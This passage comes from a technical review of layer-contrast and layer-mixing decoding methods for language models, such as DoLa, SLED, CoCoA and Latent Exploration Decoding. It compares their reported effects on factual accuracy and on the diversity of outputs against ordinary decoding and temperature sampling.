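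Layer 0 also matters when DoLa chooses the layer automatically. On news text, Chuang and colleagues found that layer 0 diverged most from the last layer for 76% of ordinary tokens and 36% of tokens in names. Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa mostly selected the shallowest layers it was allowed to use. The choice of layer still matters, since picking one at random reduced the 13B model's accuracy on FACTOR's news questions from 61.1% to 53.8%.

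### Using every layer

Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, use all the earlier layers instead of choosing one. Their method compares the last layer's logits with those of the earlier layers to estimate a distribution q that better reflects what the model knows. It then moves the last layer's logits z a little way towards that estimate. In simplified form,

z′ = z + α(q − p)

where p is the last layer's distribution and α sets the size of the step. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, p is about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). If q is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and α is 2, the new logits are about 1.27, 1.71 and 0.02, and the second token takes the lead with a probability of 0.55. Besides the step size, the main setting is how many of the top tokens to include, as *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) explains.

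*Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes SLED's estimate as a weighted average of the distributions from all the layers. In its example, a customer buys six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount. An ordinary model writes "6 x 10 =" and gets 60. Many of the intermediate layers predict another "x" after "6 x 10", which allows the discount to be applied, and SLED uses these predictions to reach the correct answer of 54.

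In this example SLED works like mixing layers rather than contrasting them, because it moves the output towards the earlier layers. Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED improved accuracy by up to 16% over both ordinary decoding and DoLa on two difficult datasets. They tested models including Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral, and decoding with SLED took about 4% longer than with DoLa.

*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a straight line to the logits across layers and uses the trend to adjust the final probabilities. It reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

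### Choosing when to contrast

DoLa contrasts layers at every token, including tokens that need no factual knowledge. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, train a small network to decide when to do it. At each step the network outputs a, which is 1 to contrast and 0 to decode normally:

score(x) = a · [log p_L(x) − log p_M(x)] + (1 − a) · log p_L(x)

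The network learns from texts whose tokens are labelled by whether they need contrast. It first learns to imitate the labels, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it to maximize the total reward over a whole text. The penalty is 5 points for missing a needed contrast and 1 point for applying an unnecessary one. Unlike DoLa and SLED, the method therefore requires labelled data and training, although the language model stays unchanged.

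Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Their TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones. For LongFact, the models write long answers, which a language model then splits into separate facts and checks. The table gives the change from ordinary decoding in percentage points, averaged over the five models.

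| Method | TruthfulQA | LongFact (share of facts correct) | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | +7.0 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| SLED | −3.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding | +12.3 | +1.3 | +4.0 | +3.7 |

Deciding when to contrast layers was clearly helpful, and the trained method improved all five models on all four measures. Its gains on TruthfulQA ranged from 1.3 points in GLM-4 to 19.8 in Mistral. DoLa and SLED were much less reliable. In GLM-4, DoLa lowered the TruthfulQA score by 7.6 points and SLED lowered it by 14.2.

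Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether a simple confidence rule could replace the trained method, contrasting layers only when the model's confidence was above 0.6, 0.7 or 0.85. On StrategyQA, the trained method beat all three versions in every model, and in Llama 3.1 all three did worse than ordinary decoding. The reverse rule, contrasting only when the model is unsure, would suit DoLa better, since its filter already leaves very confident predictions unchanged.

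### Penalising disagreement in the middle layers

DoLa rewards a token whose probability changes between layers. *Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite idea. Its method, CoCoA, penalises a phrase whose internal states change a lot in the middle third of the network, on the theory that a well-known fact produces stable states there. Both ideas could be right, because DoLa uses token probabilities near the output, while CoCoA uses hidden states much lower in the network.

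CoCoA decodes normally until at least two tokens have similar probabilities. It then continues the text from each of them to produce several candidate phrases. For each phrase S, it averages the hidden states over the phrase's tokens at every middle layer, which gives one vector H_j per layer. The disagreement is the average cosine distance between neighbouring layers:

D(S) = (1/N) Σ [1 − cos(H_j, H_(j+1))]

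where N is the number of middle layers. The main version of the method picks the phrase with the highest value of

score(S) = log p(S) · (1 + αD(S))

The logarithm is negative, so more disagreement lowers the score, especially for improbable phrases. With α = 1, a phrase with a probability of 0.30 and a disagreement of 0.3 scores −1.57, which is lower than the −1.40 for a phrase with a probability of 0.28 and a disagreement of 0.1.

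The table shows TruthfulQA scores, which are again the truthful share multiplied by the informative share. For CoCoA, it shows the better score from two ways of measuring disagreement.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8 | 44.1 | 50.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.9 | 48.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6 | 32.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.7 | 27.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 52.2 | 34.3 | 51.9 |

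CoCoA helped Llama a great deal but slightly lowered the scores of the two larger Qwen models. Much of Llama's gain in truthfulness came from comparing whole phrases, which needs no information from the middle layers. The share of truthful answers rose from 66.0% to 76.3% with the penalty switched off, and to 80.0% with it on. The penalty had a larger effect on informativeness, and it accounts for about two thirds of the gain in the combined score.

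Gains on other tasks were mostly smaller. With Llama, the share of truthful summaries rose from 73.0% to 74.3% for dialogues and from 73.1% to 76.9% for news articles, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.6% to 71.8%. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 14B matched the reference answer more often (51.2%, up from 48.3%), but the share of its answers judged truthful fell slightly, from 89.8% to 89.0%. Decoding took about 1.3 times as long as normal.

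### Confident errors about rare facts

The strongest case against layer contrast concerns errors that a model makes with near certainty. *The Alignment Paradox* tested 24 contrast settings on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, using Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. Among settings that preserved at least 97% of the correct answers, the best net gain was only two to four answers. Stronger contrast corrected more errors but also spoiled more correct answers. In Mistral, subtracting half of layer 20's normalised logits corrected 11% of the errors and spoiled 8% of the correct answers.

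The paper's explanation is that intermediate layers hold no better answer for rare facts. Suppose the decoder subtracts a fraction α of a middle layer's logits from the last layer's. The lead of a false token f over the true token t is then

[z_L(f) − z_L(t)] − α[z_mid(f) − z_mid(t)]

If the middle layer barely distinguishes the two tokens, the second bracket is close to zero and the subtraction can't close the gap. In the errors the study examined, the true token trailed by about 10 logits on average, so the false token was more than 10,000 times as probable. The gap also depended on how well known the fact was. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, the true token's median rank in Mistral was 42, compared with 6 on TriviaQA.

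This test did not reproduce DoLa. It subtracted a fixed fraction, such as 0.2 or 0.5, of a fixed layer's logits, whereas DoLa subtracts the full log-probabilities of a layer it selects for each token. The paper also describes no filter on implausible tokens, and without one the test probably exaggerates the damage. In one Qwen setting, only 1% of the correct answers stayed correct, and the true token's median rank in the errors fell from 7 to 4,533. DoLa's filter would have excluded tokens ranked that low.

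However, the filter would also have prevented most corrections. A token passes only if it is at least a tenth as probable as the top token, which means its logit must be within about 2.3 of the top one. Even when the true token ranked between second and fifth, it was 3 to 10 logits behind in 69% of cases. DoLa also leaves predictions with a probability above 0.91 unchanged, and the first token of a confident error had an average probability of about 0.95 in Mistral and 0.96 in Qwen. The real DoLa would therefore have spoiled fewer correct answers but could hardly have fixed more errors.

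A larger comparison in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Layer contrast removed 6.2% of confident errors in Mistral 7B and 3.4% in Llama 3.1 8B. A control run with ordinary decoding removed 3.7% and 3.2%, so little of the reduction can be attributed to layer contrast. In Qwen3-8B, layer contrast removed 5.7% of confident errors but also made almost a fifth of the correct answers wrong.

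The middle layers did contain some information about these errors. Linear probes on layers 16 and 24 of the original Mistral model separated confident correct answers from confident errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. However, contrasting layers to fix an error requires information about the correct token itself, not only about whether the answer is wrong.

Confident errors are also much rarer before post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* found them in at most 0.5% of answers from five base models, compared with 2.5% to 9.3% from the instruction-tuned versions. DoLa's first tests used base models. Their errors more often occurred when probability was split among several tokens, so contrasting layers had more chance to change the outcome.

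### Fluency, repetition and variety

Contrasting layers does not seem to harm grammar. Chuang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate 80 answers per model for grammar and cohesion on a scale of 1 to 10, ignoring factual accuracy. Scores rose by 0.5 to 1 point in the three smaller LLaMA models and stayed almost the same in the 65B model.

DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues added a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. The penalty improved DoLa's accuracy on StrategyQA and GSM8K but made ordinary decoding less accurate. Anyone who uses DoLa for long answers will probably need a similar penalty.

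DoLa's effect on variety is hard to predict. In the Seattle and Olympia example, it reduces the entropy from 1.20 to 0.73 bits. But if both layers give one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, both ratios are 1, so DoLa makes the tokens equally likely and entropy rises from 0.72 to 1 bit. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for most of their tests, which produces a single answer per question, so those tests don't measure how much repeated samples differ.

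An earlier method contrasted layers to make text from small GPT-2 models more diverse and coherent, but it increased hallucination. DoLa also failed on a small model, GPT-2 Medium, where it reduced accuracy on FACTOR's news questions from 41.0% to 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models store too little factual knowledge for their layers to differ usefully.

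### From common misconceptions to other facts

Contrasting layers works unusually well on TruthfulQA because its questions have popular wrong answers. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA 33B wrote that people should wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person, but with DoLa it correctly wrote that they can do so immediately. Discounting a familiar phrase helps in such cases because the phrase is wrong. On most factual questions the familiar answer is right, so discounting it helps less and can make the output worse.

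The gains mostly did not carry over to open-ended facts on LongFact, the most direct test of this. DoLa raised the average TruthfulQA score by 7 points but the share of correct facts in long answers by only 0.1. Even the trained method gained 0.2 to 2.2 points on LongFact, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues used only 120 of its prompts. Much of DoLa's gain on TruthfulQA came from informativeness, which rose by 9.5 points on average, while truthfulness rose by 3.2.

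DoLa increased refusals in Qwen2.5, the opposite of its effect in the early LLaMA models. Subbalakshmi and colleagues found that the share of TruthfulQA questions the model declined to answer rose from 6.0% to 30.5% in the 7B model and from 22.5% to 54.5% in the 14B model. The extra refusals raised truthfulness scores but made the models much less useful. Among the questions each model answered, the share of true answers rose by about 6 points in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and fell by 2.7 points in Qwen2.5 32B.

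DoLa did worse on the other tasks in that study. With Qwen2.5 14B, the share of truthful answers to Natural Questions fell from 89.8% to 81.3%, even though the prompts included supporting text. The truthfulness of Llama's dialogue summaries fell by 3.9 points, and the share of programming problems a code model solved fell from 32.3% to 13.8%. These figures may understate what DoLa can do, because Subbalakshmi and colleagues always contrasted with the upper half of the network, whereas Chuang and colleagues had found that the lower half works better for long passages and reasoning.

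Layer contrast is most likely to help when a model has learned the correct answer but gives similar probability to a common error. For open-ended questions, the evidence favours using a trained rule to decide when to contrast layers over applying DoLa to every token, but even the trained rule is likely to improve factual accuracy by only a point or two.

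## Whether intermediate layers can restore diversity

Layer contrast is meant to improve a single answer, but some people want several different answers. Post-training makes those harder to get because a model's repeated samples become much more alike. Intermediate layers usually spread their probability over more tokens than the last layer does, so mixing their predictions into the last layer's might restore some of the lost variety, though it could also just add errors.

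### How far post-training narrows the output

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the narrowing with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is choosing among at each step:

B = exp( H(Y) / N )

H(Y) is the entropy of the whole output in nats, and N is its length in tokens. A ten-token output is one of about 1,000 equally likely texts if the branching factor is 2, and one of about six if it is 1.2.

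Yang and colleagues drew 50 outputs per prompt from Llama models on tasks that ranged from exam questions to story writing. Post-trained versions generally had a branching factor two to five times lower than the base versions. At the start of an answer, post-training could reduce it from 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

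A model with few options left should be less sensitive to sampling settings. To test this, Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on the science and maths part of MMLU under two settings. One used a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the tokens that hold the top 90% of the probability, and the other sampled from all tokens at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Cautious | Unrestricted | Relative loss |
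|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, post-trained | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

The paper summarises the accuracy losses as up to 31% for base models and typically under 10% for post-trained ones. This oversimplifies the results, since one of the three post-trained models lost almost 20%, but each post-trained Llama did lose much less than its base version. The test is also indirect, because it measures how much random sampling harms accuracy, not how much the answers differ.

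In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) directly measured how similar a model's answers are by sampling ten short answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouping those with similar wording. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the post-trained version. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58.

Liu then tried three other sampling settings on the post-trained model, but none reduced the share of questions with a single group, which was 30.0% in two cases and 33.5% in the third. This is unsurprising, because all three settings narrow the distribution compared with plain sampling at a temperature of 1. In a smaller test that included a higher temperature, the share fell from 62% at 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. Sampling settings can therefore restore some variety, though far from all of it.

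The problem is also much worse in some models than in others. The share was 5.5% for post-trained Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for post-trained Mistral 7B. On 50 questions, raising the limit on answer length from 40 to 200 tokens cut the share for Qwen from 32% to 8%, partly because longer answers have more room to differ in wording.

The two studies disagree about which stage of post-training reduces diversity more. In a family of models based on Mistral 7B, Liu found that the share of single-group questions rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers, and to 4.0% after training on human preferences. Yang and colleagues tested another set of models on story writing, where the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example answers, then only slightly further, to 2.17, after training on preferences. The studies used different models, tasks and measures. A model can lose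 many possible wordings at each step before all ten of its answers become alike.

### Adding up the upper layers

Tan and colleagues designed Latent Exploration Decoding for reasoning models whose last-layer distribution has become so sharp that raising the temperature no longer helps much. For each model, they recorded the distribution at every layer for about a million generated tokens. In most of the models, entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers and then dropped steeply in the last few. Their readout omits the final normalisation at earlier layers, which may exaggerate the drop.

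They also tracked how much probability each layer gave to the last layer's top-ranked tokens. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the last layer typically gave more than 90% to its top token and more than 99% to its top two. The early layers gave these tokens almost nothing, and their share grew gradually through the upper layers.

The decoder uses this upper region. By default, it takes the last layer's eight most probable tokens as candidates and looks up their probabilities in each of the last eight layers. It then forms a running sum from the last layer L down to each layer l, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities sum to one:

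P_l(v) = Σ p_i(v) / Σ Σ p_i(u)

The sums run over layers i from l to L, and the denominator also sums over all candidates u. The decoder picks the one of these eight distributions with the highest entropy.

Suppose the last layer gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The layer below gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, with the remaining 0.15 on other tokens. The layer below that gives them 0.40, 0.02 and 0.01.

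| Layers in the sum | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.32 bits |
| Last two | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.89 bits |
| Last three | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.82 bits |

The decoder chooses the sum over two layers, which makes B more than four times as likely as under the last layer alone. But it samples from that sum only 5% of the time. It samples from the last layer with a probability equal to that layer's confidence, here 0.95, so B's overall chance rises only from 4% to 4.7%. If the last layer's confidence were 0.5, the decoder would use the sum half the time.

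Latent Exploration Decoding therefore has most of its effect where the model is already unsure. Small changes can still add up, because a typical solution from Qwen3-4B-Thinking is about 12,000 tokens long. The method applies only during reasoning, and ordinary decoding produces the final answer. The method needs no training and ran at about 92% of normal speed in a test with many simultaneous requests, compared with 73% for DoLa.

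### Small gains in finding a correct answer

Tan and colleagues report average gains of 0.61 percentage points in pass@1 and 1.03 points in pass@16 across five models and six benchmarks. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@16 after it. AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students.

| Benchmark | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Latent Exploration Decoding |
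|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.5 / 90.0 | 76.3 / 90.0 | 78.3 / 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.2 / 90.0 | 72.1 / 86.7 | 76.5 / 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 95.2 / 97.4 | 95.1 / 97.4 | 95.2 / 97.4 |
| MATH-500 | 97.9 / 99.2 | 97.9 / 99.4 | 97.9 / 99.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.7 / 83.3 | 64.4 / 87.4 | 64.9 / 85.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.8 / 75.3 | 61.3 / 75.3 | 63.1 / 77.1 |
| Average | 78.2 / 89.2 | 77.8 / 89.3 | 79.3 / 89.9 |

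These differences are small. The pass@16 figures imply that Latent Exploration Decoding solved ten more of the benchmarks' 2,356 problems than ordinary decoding did, and that DoLa solved eight more. Over half of the average gain in pass@1 comes from the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. Tan and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

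Contrasting layers, as DoLa does, and mixing them push the output in opposite directions, yet both methods raised average pass@16 in the same four models and lowered it in the fifth, QwQ-32B. Both could be using real information, because they use different layers and DoLa's contrast was with the lower part of the network. A simpler explanation is that any modest disturbance of a very sharp distribution may help a little, whatever its direction.

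QwQ-32B is an exception. Its entropy falls sharply in the early layers, then fluctuates, and rises at the last layer. A method that relies on the last layer having lower entropy than the layers below it has little diversity to restore in such a model. With the method, average pass@16 fell slightly, from 90.1% to 89.9%.

The number of layers used had a moderate effect on accuracy. As Tan and colleagues added layers below the last one in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, accuracy first rose clearly, then levelled off at about 12 layers in total, the top third of this 36-layer network. Adding much lower layers reduced accuracy slightly. Those layers give the candidates almost no probability, so including them changes the sum very little. The default of eight layers is a compromise that saves computation.

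The method may be more useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model has to try different solutions to learn from the ones that succeed. Tan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on about 750 maths problems, one with ordinary sampling and the other with Latent Exploration Decoding. Tested with ordinary decoding, the copies scored 42.0% and 43.1% respectively, up from 31.3% before training. The difference between them suggests the extra exploration improved the model itself, although a gap of about eight problems in a single run is weak evidence.

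None of these results measures variety of content. Sixteen nearly identical correct solutions get the same pass@16 score as 16 different ones, and 16 inventive but wrong solutions score zero. Tan and colleagues did not report how much the sampled solutions differed from one another. Their results are evidence that the method finds a few more correct answers, but they don't show that a user would get a wider range of stories or opinions.

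### Rewarding states that are hard to predict

*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Exploratory Sampling, which uses a model's first and last layers to detect repetition. While the model writes several answers in parallel, a small network trains on them to predict the last layer's state from the first layer's. Its predictions are therefore accurate when the model repeats a familiar line of thought and poor when the model does something new.

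The decoder turns the predicted state into logits with the model's own output matrix and pushes the real logits z away from the predicted ones:

z_new = z + β(z − z_pred)

The main experiments used a β of 0.25. If the small network predicts the model's probabilities perfectly, they don't change. Suppose instead that the model gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while the small network predicted 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The second option is more likely than predicted, so its probability rises to about 0.37, and the first option's falls to 0.53.

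The formula resembles DoLa's, but the small network learns to forecast the final state and keeps learning during generation, so an idea gets less of a boost once several answers have used it. The method also never generates text from the first layer's own prediction, which would be close to useless.

Zeng and colleagues measured diversity in two ways. One is the average similarity between the samples' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. The other is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. For 16 samples, it ranges from 1 if all are the same to 16 if all are completely different.

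In a test of Exploratory Sampling, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 continuations for each of 2,000 stories, working from the 32 words just before the midpoint. The Vendi score rose from 1.62 to 1.67 and similarity fell from 0.58 to 0.57, both very small changes. Perplexity, measured by a smaller model, improved from 4.08 to 3.55. A language model also ranked the outputs of three decoding methods from best to worst. Exploratory Sampling's average rank for diversity was 1.63, better than ordinary sampling's 1.97, but its average rank for quality was 1.97, worse than ordinary sampling's 1.83. Low perplexity means that text is predictable, not that it is well written, so the small loss in the quality ranking should count for more than the improvement in perplexity.

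The gains on maths look larger. The diversity of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rose from 0.32 to 0.46. Those values are below the Vendi score's minimum of 1, so they must be on some other scale, and the size of the change is hard to judge. In one example, all 16 solutions from ordinary sampling took almost the same approach to a problem about walking speed. With Exploratory Sampling, some solutions found a different unknown first and one used trial and error.

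The cost shows up when there are few attempts. Over three random seeds on AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B had these results:

| Attempts | Ordinary sampling | Exploratory Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.4% | 46.2% |
| 16 | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| 32 | 56.0% | 61.3% |
| 64 | 58.9% | 67.8% |

We would expect this from real exploration, where more attempts go to unlikely ideas that occasionally work. On AIME 2024, pass@64 rose from 70.0% to 80.0%, and pass@8 did not fall. Each set has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain is three problems.

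Effects on single-answer accuracy varied by model. For Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 fell from 10.7% to 9.5% on AIME 2024, while for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it rose from 57.2% to 62.7%. Exploration is good at finding rare solutions, but a majority vote discards them. When Zeng and colleagues chose the most common of Qwen3-8B's 32 answers instead of checking each one, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

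The most useful experiment replaced the difference between the real and predicted states with random noise of the same size. On AIME 2024, pass@64 was 70.0% with noise, the same as with ordinary sampling, and 80.0% with the actual difference. On AIME 2025, it was 58.9% with ordinary sampling, 60.0% with noise and 63.9% with the actual difference. So the gain depends on the direction of the change, not just its size.

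### Giving some layers their old weights back

Selective Layer Restoration changes the model instead of the decoder. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) takes a post-trained model and replaces one block of consecutive layers with the same layers from before post-training. The hybrid needs no further training and runs at the same speed.

To choose the block, they use prompts such as a request for a random whole number from 0 to 5. Quality is the total probability on permitted answers, and diversity is the entropy across those answers. They test every possible block, discard those whose quality falls below 90% of the post-trained model's, and keep the most diverse. The search takes 30 minutes to an hour on one GPU. With layers numbered from zero, the search selected layers 12 to 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, 12 to 27 in Qwen2.5 7B and 17 to 27 in Gemma 2 9B.

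For poems, stories and jokes, Zhang, Wang and Soh drew 32 samples per prompt and defined diversity as one minus the samples' average embedding similarity. Diversity rose by an average of 42.5%, while quality, as scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell by 2.1%. Averaging the old and new weights across the whole network raised diversity by only 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. The 42.5% is approximate because Qwen's diversity scores for poems and stories are identical to three decimal places under all three methods, which looks like a copying error.

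Open questions with many correct answers show the difference more clearly. Zhang, Wang and Soh drew 128 answers to each of 40 such questions. When asked to name a national park in the United States, the post-trained Llama kept answering "Yellowstone", while the hybrid also named Acadia, the Everglades and Glacier, among others. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct, then the percentage of all listed correct answers that appeared at least once. The two middle columns show controls that restore the same number of layers at the start or end of the network.

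| Model | Post-trained | First layers restored | Last layers restored | Selected layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 / 20.4 | 97.0 / 20.1 | 90.1 / 27.4 | 96.8 / 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9 / 8.6 | 97.4 / 7.9 | 69.5 / 20.6 | 97.8 / 22.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.4 / 9.6 | 99.2 / 9.4 | 95.1 / 23.0 | 97.8 / 30.7 |

Coverage more than doubled in every model, while correctness fell by about two percentage points. Because coverage counts different correct answers, this is much stronger evidence of varied content than a change in pass@16. Restoring the first layers did not help in any model, so the narrowing seems to depend on changes in higher layers.

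For Qwen, however, the two right-hand columns should describe the same hybrid, because layers 12 to 27 are the last 16 of the model's 28 layers. The columns' correctness scores differ by 28 points, so the paper must misreport either the selected block or the control. The evidence for choosing the block carefully therefore comes from Llama and Gemma.

The reasoning gains are large but less convincing. On 100 GSM8K problems, pass@64 rose from 66.3% to 94.7% for Llama and from 26.3% to 84.2% for Gemma. But Zhang, Wang and Soh selected problems that the post-trained model had failed when it always chose its most likely token. Any reasonably able model that makes different mistakes would have an advantage on these problems, and the test doesn't show how many problems the hybrid fails that the post-trained model solved.

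### Real alternatives or noise

Much of the spread in intermediate layers is noise, since most of the tokens that these layers favour and the last layer does not are unusable. When Tan and colleagues removed the restriction to the last layer's top candidates, the model fell into endless loops and most outputs ran to the length limit, so they stopped the experiment.

Noise remains even among the candidates. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking sampled from the mixture at every reasoning token, with the restriction still in place, average pass@1 fell from 79.3% to 64.6%, pass@16 fell from 89.9% to 83.2%, and outputs became a third longer. If the mixture held equally good alternatives at most steps, using it more often should not have made it harder to find one correct solution in 16 attempts.

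The weight of each layer also matters. Normally, a layer that puts little probability on the candidates has little influence on the sum. When Tan and colleagues rescaled every layer to count equally, both scores fell below those of ordinary decoding, apparently because layers that put little probability on the candidates rank them poorly.

Some evidence suggests that intermediate layers also hold useful alternatives. On one AIME 2025 problem, the last layer strongly favoured "actually" at one point during ordinary decoding, and the model went on checking cases one by one until it ran out of space. The layers below still gave some probability to "wait". Latent Exploration Decoding chose that word, and the model re-examined the problem and found an efficient solution. This example shows that changing one word can redirect a long solution, though not how often this happens.

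When Tan and colleagues applied the final normalisation to the earlier layers, pass@16 reached 90.7%, the highest of any version, but pass@1 dropped to 78.0%, just below ordinary decoding. More problems had at least one correct solution although fewer attempts succeeded, the same trade-off that Zeng and colleagues found on AIME 2025. Tan and colleagues did not run a random-noise test as Zeng and colleagues did, so it remains unclear how much of the gain depends on what the earlier layers contain.

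High entropy in the middle layers is also not evidence that the options lost in post-training survive there. Ali and colleagues found that GPT models narrow their predictions with depth too, so part of the drop in entropy comes from how a transformer reaches a prediction. Showing that the lost options survive would require comparing the middle layers' candidates with the answers the same model gave before post-training.

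Even if the options survive in the intermediate layers, Latent Exploration Decoding's filter prevents it from recovering a token that post-training has pushed out of the last layer's top eight. It can only raise tokens still in the top eight, for example from fourth place to second. Restoring pre-trained weights can recover excluded tokens because it changes the last layer's ranking.

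## Whether choosing a layer beats changing the temperature

Raising the temperature also makes answers more varied, and every decoder already supports it. Decoding from an earlier layer is therefore useful only if it produces fewer errors than raising the temperature at equal diversity, or more diversity at an equal error rate.

An accuracy score alone can't show whether choosing a layer beats changing the temperature, because a decoder that repeats one correct answer 50 times has perfect accuracy and no variety. A score that combines accuracy and diversity, such as the balanced score that He and colleagues use, isn't much better, because its ranking depends on how it weights the two. Reporting both at one setting per method can also mislead. Suppose one method has a 6% error rate and a diversity of 0.3, and another has a 10% error rate and a diversity of 0.4. The second method may behave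 just as the first would at a higher temperature.

Researchers can compare methods by running each at several settings and plotting a curve of errors against diversity. One method beats another wherever it makes fewer errors at the same diversity. Some studies reduce each curve to a single number, such as the area under it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) instead takes the best points reached by any method and calculates each method's share of them. But curves can cross, so one method may suit a user who wants a little variety and another a user who wants a lot.

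### Mixing and temperature in a worked example

Suppose a question has two correct answers and one tempting wrong one, each a single token. The table compares higher temperatures with equal mixes of the last layer and an earlier one.

| Method | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Last layer, temperature 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
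| Last layer, temperature 2 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Mix with a layer at (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Mix with a layer at (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The first mix makes fewer errors than temperature 2 and gives the second correct answer more often. It makes as many errors as temperature 1.5 but gives the second correct answer 24% of the time instead of 16%. The other mix is much worse than either temperature.

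The difference comes from how well the earlier layer separates the second correct answer from the wrong one. At the last layer, the second correct answer is four times as probable as the wrong one. Temperature 2 cuts that ratio to two, and higher temperatures push it towards one. Mixing moves it towards the earlier layer's ratio, which is four in the first case and a quarter in the second. Unlike temperature, mixing can reverse the order of the two answers, as it does in the second case.

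Temperature also works better when the decoder first removes unlikely tokens. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's (DoLa's filter is the same rule with a fraction of 0.1). With a fraction of 0.05, the cutoff here is 0.045, so min-p removes only the wrong answer. Temperature 2 then gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, with no errors, which beats the good mix. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.09 and only the first answer remains. If the wrong answer had 0.08 and the second correct one 0.02, min-p at 0.05 would keep the wrong one.

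Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, show mathematically when temperature alone is enough. They look for the sampling rule with the highest pass@n, subject to a minimum entropy and a limit on how implausible the text may be to the model. The best rule is

q(v) ∝ ( p(v) · e^(ηV(v)) )^(1/T)

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, T is the temperature, V(v) reflects how likely an answer that continues with v is to pass the final test, and η is the weight on that information. If V is 1 for the correct answers in the example and 0 for the wrong one, and η and T are both 2, the probabilities become 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04. The second correct answer is then about as likely as at temperature 2 alone, and the wrong answer is less than half as likely.

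If the average log-probability of a whole answer already tracks its correctness perfectly, V adds nothing, and the best rule is temperature applied to whole answers. Ordinary per-token temperature approximates this rule under further conditions. For this goal, then, an earlier layer can improve on temperature only if it holds information about correctness that the last layer's probabilities lack. Papagiannis and colleagues get such information by looking a few tokens ahead at uncertain steps, not from earlier layers. Their practical decoder had the best pass@n in 16 of 18 programming tests.

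### What temperature costs in accuracy

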